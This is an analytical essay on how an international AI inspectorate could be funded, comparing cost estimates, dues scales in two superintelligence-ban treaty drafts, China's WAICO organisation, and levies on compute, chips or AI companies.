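No international organisation inspects AI companies or their data centres, and the official and industry proposals leave open who would pay for one. The UN has a panel of 40 experts that assesses the evidence on AI but cannot make or enforce rules, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). The UN also opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. In May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States, with China as a member, that would set safety benchmarks and share information about risks, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). China has founded its own organisation, without the United States, to promote cooperation on AI. The best sources for an inspectorate's financing rules are two unofficial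 treaty drafts from 2025.

### How much money is at stake?

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Justin Curl, 2024) estimates what an AI organisation would cost, based on the budgets of 20 existing international bodies. A body that enforces standards, as the IAEA does, would need $50 million to $500 million a year, and one that coordinates policy would need about the same. A body that only summarises the science would need $5 million to $50 million, and one that responds to crises $100 million to $1 billion. Joint research, or sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, would cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

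At current UN rates, an inspectorate in Curl's range would cost the United States between $11 million and $110 million a year, and China slightly less.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated the inspectors' workload instead. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, while the world had somewhere between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, and only some of those held the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors would not have to examine every chip, because a random sample is enough to catch a large violation. If a violation takes *M* chips out of *N* in the world, the number they must examine to catch it with probability *p* is about

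ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

If the world had 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed at the time, and a violation required 100,000 of them, inspectors would need about 58,000 examinations a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If 10,000 chips were enough for a violation, they would need ten times as many. Baker estimates that the IAEA already examines around 140,000 items a year.

Baker concludes that inspections would cost less than the IAEA's or roughly the same, but counts anything up to ten times as much as "roughly the same". The estimate therefore does not rule out a budget well above Curl's range. Companies have also built many more data centres since 2023.

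Even a few hundred million dollars would be a small expense for either government, so neither would have much reason to withhold its dues just to save money. Either might withhold them to influence the inspectors, or the inspectors might lose money in a wider round of cuts, as seems to have happened at the OPCW in 2026.

Curl also offers five principles for raising the money:

- Dues should reflect what each member gains from the organisation.
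- Members in real difficulty should get more time to pay, while those that simply refuse should lose privileges.
- The core work should survive the loss of every voluntary contribution.
- Formal rules should govern gifts that come with conditions.
- The organisation should earn part of its own income.

The third principle is particularly important for inspectors, who are bound to upset their donors eventually. But Curl, writing in October 2024, treated obligatory dues as the stable part of a budget. A few months later the United States stopped paying its UN dues.

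### Two treaty drafts

The first draft, from September 2025, is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency to verify a ban.

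The second draft appeared two months later, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a smaller technical body to coordinate verification. Both drafts have an Executive Council and a director-general, but they divide the costs and the power very differently.

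| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays dues | All parties | Only members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| How they divide the dues | On a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling that the Council sets | As the Council decides |
| Who adopts the budget | All parties, with one vote each | The Council, by consensus |
| Who can recall the director-general | A two-thirds majority of a 15-member Council | The Council, by consensus |

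The September draft does not give a figure for the ceiling. If every UN member joined and the Council chose 22 percent, the United States and China would together owe 42 percent of the dues. The five permanent members of the Security Council would owe 52 percent. They would also hold permanent seats on this Council, a third of the total, but would have only five of more than 190 votes when the full membership adopted the budget. In 1985 Congress started withholding UN dues over a similar gap between what the United States paid and its share of the budget vote.

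The Council would set the ceiling by simple majority, so its ten elected members could in principle lower it to 10 percent or raise it to 40 even if all five permanent members objected. But large payers would probably bargain over it. A government in arrears could offer to pay in return for a lower ceiling, as the United States did in 2000. Writing the ceiling into the treaty would make such bargaining harder, but it would also make the ceiling harder to adjust as members joined or left.

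The draft should also specify whether recalling the director-general takes two-thirds of all members or two-thirds of those present and voting. With 15 members, the first rule would require ten votes. Under the second, if only ten members attended, which is enough for a quorum, seven votes would be sufficient, or fewer if some abstained. At the OPCW, José Bustani survived a vote that required two-thirds of all members, then lost his job in one that counted only those present and voting.

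A 22 percent ceiling is impossible under the November draft, because its two payers would together cover only 44 percent of the budget. At least one of them has to pay 50 percent or more. If they split the costs equally and one stopped paying, a body that had a two-month reserve and could cut 5 percent of its spending would run out of money in four to five months.

But either government could get its way without stopping its payments. The Council adopts the budget by consensus, so either can block it. Either can also veto any decision of the technical body. Recalling the director-general takes both governments, but either can refuse to reappoint one at the end of a four-year term, so a director-general who wants a second term has to keep both satisfied. As Article III is worded, either government could also block a short-notice inspection on its own territory, because the Council approves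 those inspections by consensus.

The draft is also unclear about what happens if the two cannot agree on a budget. When the Council fails to reach consensus, "the proposed changes are not adopted". That could mean last year's budget continues or the body has no budget at all. A clause keeping the old budget in force until the Council agrees on a new one would make the veto much less valuable.

Adding members to the Council would not change much. Suppose it grew to the five permanent members of the Security Council. The UN already calculates how to divide dues among these five, because they share the cost of other countries' peacekeeping discounts. The United Nations' *Peacekeeping Assessments* lists China's share as 38.5 percent, France's as 7.4 and Russia's as 4.0. That leaves about 42 percent for the United States and nearly 8 for the United Kingdom. With a 22 percent ceiling, four of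 the five would pay 22 percent each and Russia would pay the remaining 12. The shares would be nearly equal, but each of the five could still block the budget.

Scher and colleagues gave the two governments these powers deliberately because they think no agreement can work without both countries. Their draft also relies less on the central body than the September draft does. The United States and China would keep using their own intelligence services to check on each other, and inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve in writing any training run above a set amount of computation. This arrangement is modeled on the American–Soviet missile treaties, under which each side verified the other's compliance. If the technical body ran out of money, Washington and Beijing would still know a good deal about each other.

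Other countries would know much less, and would depend largely on the technical body to learn whether the two leading AI powers were obeying the rules. They would have to follow the same rules themselves, moving any cluster of AI chips worth more than roughly $500,000 into monitored facilities and accepting limits on research, but would have no vote on the Council. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council might never grow beyond the two leading powers.

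The largest payers can lose a vote under the September draft, which gives them a reason to withhold money. They don't need to withhold it under the November draft, because they cannot lose a vote. A ceiling might make withholding less of a problem under the September draft, but it would not affect the payers' control over votes under the November draft.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Most members are in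 Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the larger ones include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.

WAICO's job is to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and align members' rules and technical standards, all for civilian uses only. It will not inspect anyone, but it is the newest intergovernmental organisation for AI, and its founders had to settle how to divide costs when one member's economy is far larger than all the others.

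They based dues on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, finds that choice hard to explain. He says the governing Council may also consider members' development and capacity to pay.

The UN scale suggests one explanation. For 2025–2027, WAICO's 29 original signatories together pay about 25.6 percent of the UN budget, and China alone pays 20.0 percent of the UN budget. If they divided WAICO's costs in the same proportions without a ceiling, China would pay about 78 percent. With the eight later members included, it would still pay between 76 and 77 percent.

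A 22 percent ceiling would create a different problem. The points taken off China's bill would push Russia above 22 percent, and the points taken off Russia's would push Brazil just above it too:

| Share of WAICO dues, in percent | UN scale without a ceiling | With a 22 percent ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| China | 78 | 22 |
| Russia | 8 | 22 |
| Brazil | 5.5 | 22 |
| Other 26 signatories together | 8 | 34 |

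The 26 smaller members would pay over four times as much, mostly to reduce the bill of the country that proposed the organisation. Many of them presumably joined to get help with AI and would not accept that.

A ceiling works only if the other members can afford to make up the difference. A 22 percent ceiling requires at least five members, since four would cover at most 88 percent of the budget. WAICO's agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and three members would cover at most 66 percent.

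The same ceiling causes little trouble in a nearly universal organisation. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) recalculates the UN scale for its own members with a 22 percent limit. The United States never joined that convention, so China would owe about 25 percent without the limit, which probably brings its share down to 22. Algeria's share rises from 0.087 percent on the UN scale to 0.113 percent, partly because the United States is absent, but its whole bill in 2025 was under $16,000.

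Postal classes need no ceiling to narrow the gap between members' dues. On the UN scale, China pays about 20,000 times as much as Lesotho, while the top postal class pays 50 times as much as a member with one unit. At 50 units, China would pay a third of WAICO's dues if the other 28 signatories totalled 100 units, and a fifth if they totalled 200. Small countries would pay more than on an uncapped UN scale, but the classes at least need no clause that visibly favours China.

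China's share of WAICO's dues may be a poor guide to its share of the organisation's income. The agreement also allows gifts from governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. China hosts the headquarters and could easily give far more than its dues. Curl recommends stricter rules for gifts, taking them from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. They include a minimum number of donors for each project and a ceiling on the share of a programme that any one donor can fund.

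WAICO is not yet fully operating. China's legislature ratified its founding agreement on 6 November, according to the decision in the Beijing Daily (北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026)). China was the first to ratify of the 38 founding members at the time, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). If the agreement took effect with only three members, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could then be enough to pass a decision.

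### Charging by computing power

Curl's first principle, that dues should reflect what members gain, already has precedents. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. The obvious measure for an AI inspectorate would be computing power, since inspectors would spend most of their time where the chips are.

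The tonnage rule shifts costs away from the great powers by making shipping registries such as Panama and Liberia some of the maritime agency's largest payers. Dues based on computing power would shift costs toward the great powers. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, The Next Web reported. Together they would owe about 90 percent of the dues, compared with 42 percent on the UN scale. If the United States then stopped paying, a body with a two-month reserve would run out of money in less than three months.

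A 22 percent ceiling would undo most of this, but it would also undo the reason for charging by computing power. With both the United States and China capped at 22 percent, the rest of the world would owe 56 percent of the dues while holding only 10 percent of the computing power. It owes 58 percent on the UN scale, so counting chips would barely change how the dues are split between the two large payers and everyone else.

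The method would also give governments another reason to hide chips, because each undeclared chip would lower their dues. The savings would be small compared with the cost of a secret AI project, so they would rarely determine whether a government hid chips. But dues would be based on the same figures that inspectors were supposed to check, whereas national income comes from statistics that governments produce for many other purposes.

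A 75 percent share is politically hard to imagine. Since 1994, Congress has objected to paying more than 25 percent of UN peacekeeping costs. Here the United States would pay three times that share, for inspectors who would spend most of their time on American companies. Curl accepts that any formula of this kind would need a cap.

### Charging the companies

An inspectorate could also charge the companies it inspects. Curl counts about 45 companies that can afford to build their own general-purpose AI models. If each paid around $200,000 for an audit, the fees would raise about $9 million a year. That is nearly a fifth of the cost of the cheapest inspectorate in his range, but less than 2 percent of the cost of the most expensive. To cover a budget of $250 million, the 45 companies would have to pay an average of $5.6 million each. They could afford it, since American listed companies already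 spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with one law on financial reporting.

An AI verification body risks becoming dependent on the companies it inspects. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI evaluations with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. AI companies now similarly choose and pay their own outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, but disputes soon followed over what the evaluators could publish.

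As a remedy, they propose a compulsory common fund. Companies would pay in advance but have no part in running the fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors in the United States, already collects compulsory fees from listed companies. By contrast, Meta uses an irrevocable trust to fund the board that reviews its content decisions, but the trust needs periodic top-ups, so the board still depends on Meta's goodwill.

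A common fund would stop companies from shopping for a lenient inspector, but an international body would need a way to collect from companies that refused to pay. The American accounting board can collect its fees because American law requires companies to pay them, and an AI inspectorate would need similar laws in each country. Since companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, the inspectorate would still depend mainly on those two governments.

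The dependence would take a different form, though. A government can stop paying dues by doing nothing, but to stop company fees it would have to repeal a law or refuse to enforce it. In the United States, the money would not pass through the federal budget, so neither Congress nor the president could withhold it in the usual way. That would have helped in 2025, when the administration withheld most of its payments to the UN system. It would probably make less difference in China, where companies are unlikely to pay a foreign inspector against the government's wishes.

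A levy on chips would be easier to collect. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, as MIRI points out. The levy would reach almost every buyer, but it would make the inspectorate dependent on these three companies and the governments that regulate them.

### Would Washington and Beijing stop paying together?

Each government would join a verification body largely to have the other inspected. If both stopped paying, each would lose information about the other's data centres that its own intelligence services could not replace. Each would also wonder whether the other had proposed stopping because it had something to hide. An open, coordinated refusal to pay therefore seems unlikely while both still want the agreement.

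The recent behaviour of China and the United States at the UN does not suggest coordination either. In 2025 China finished paying its regular dues on 29 October, while the United States had still not paid at the start of December, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). But for nearly ten months of that year, the UN lacked full payment from either country.

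One stoppage could also lead to the other. The UN does many things for the United States that have nothing to do with China, but an AI inspectorate that could not enter China would be of little use to Washington. The United States would be paying at least a fifth of the budget for inspections of its own companies but not their main competitors. China would have the same objection if American sites refused inspectors.

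This makes the risk much greater than if the two decisions were independent. If each government stops paying in one year out of ten for its own reasons, and also has a 50 percent chance of stopping when the other does, both stop in about one year out of ten instead of one in a hundred. These probabilities are invented, but even a considerably weaker link would greatly increase the risk.

Whether the United States stayed in the agreement would depend more on China admitting inspectors than on China paying its dues. If China paid late but still let inspectors in, the United States would keep most of what it wanted from the agreement and might even cover the shortfall. It would have little reason to stay if China barred inspectors, even if China kept paying, and a ceiling on dues would have no effect in that case.

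Curl's second principle suggests that losing access to the inspectors' findings would be a suitable penalty for members of a verification body that did not pay. A government that joined to watch its rival would mind that much more than losing a vote in a general assembly. The penalty would also be dangerous, because a government that could no longer see what its rival was doing might assume the worst and restart its own work. The threat would be weaker under the November draft, where both governments keep their own means of checking.

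The American and Chinese governments might also both resent the inspecting body. Under either draft, the director-general could tighten the limits on AI training for thirty days without asking the Council first. That would affect American and Chinese companies at the same time, and they would complain to their governments. Demands for access to secret chip designs or unreleased models could have the same effect. Under the November draft, either government could veto the tighter limits after thirty days. Under the September draft, a majority of the Council could keep them in place over both governments' objections, which would give the two a shared reason to withhold payment.

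Even then, they could press for a budget so small that the inspectors could do little, and then pay their shares in full and on time. This would draw less attention than refusing to pay. Under the November draft they could adopt such a budget on their own. Under the September draft they would need other votes, but governments that wanted lower dues might well supply them. Large Western contributors did something similar for decades at the IAEA and other UN agencies. A ceiling would not prevent this, because it limits each state's share of the budget without keeping the total large enough.

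The nuclear record suggests that this is the most likely form of joint pressure. Baker found that rivals accepted inspection of each other, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But when negotiating verification, governments also pushed to protect secrets, limit costs and preserve their sovereignty. The IAEA's early system focused on sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened it only after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections.
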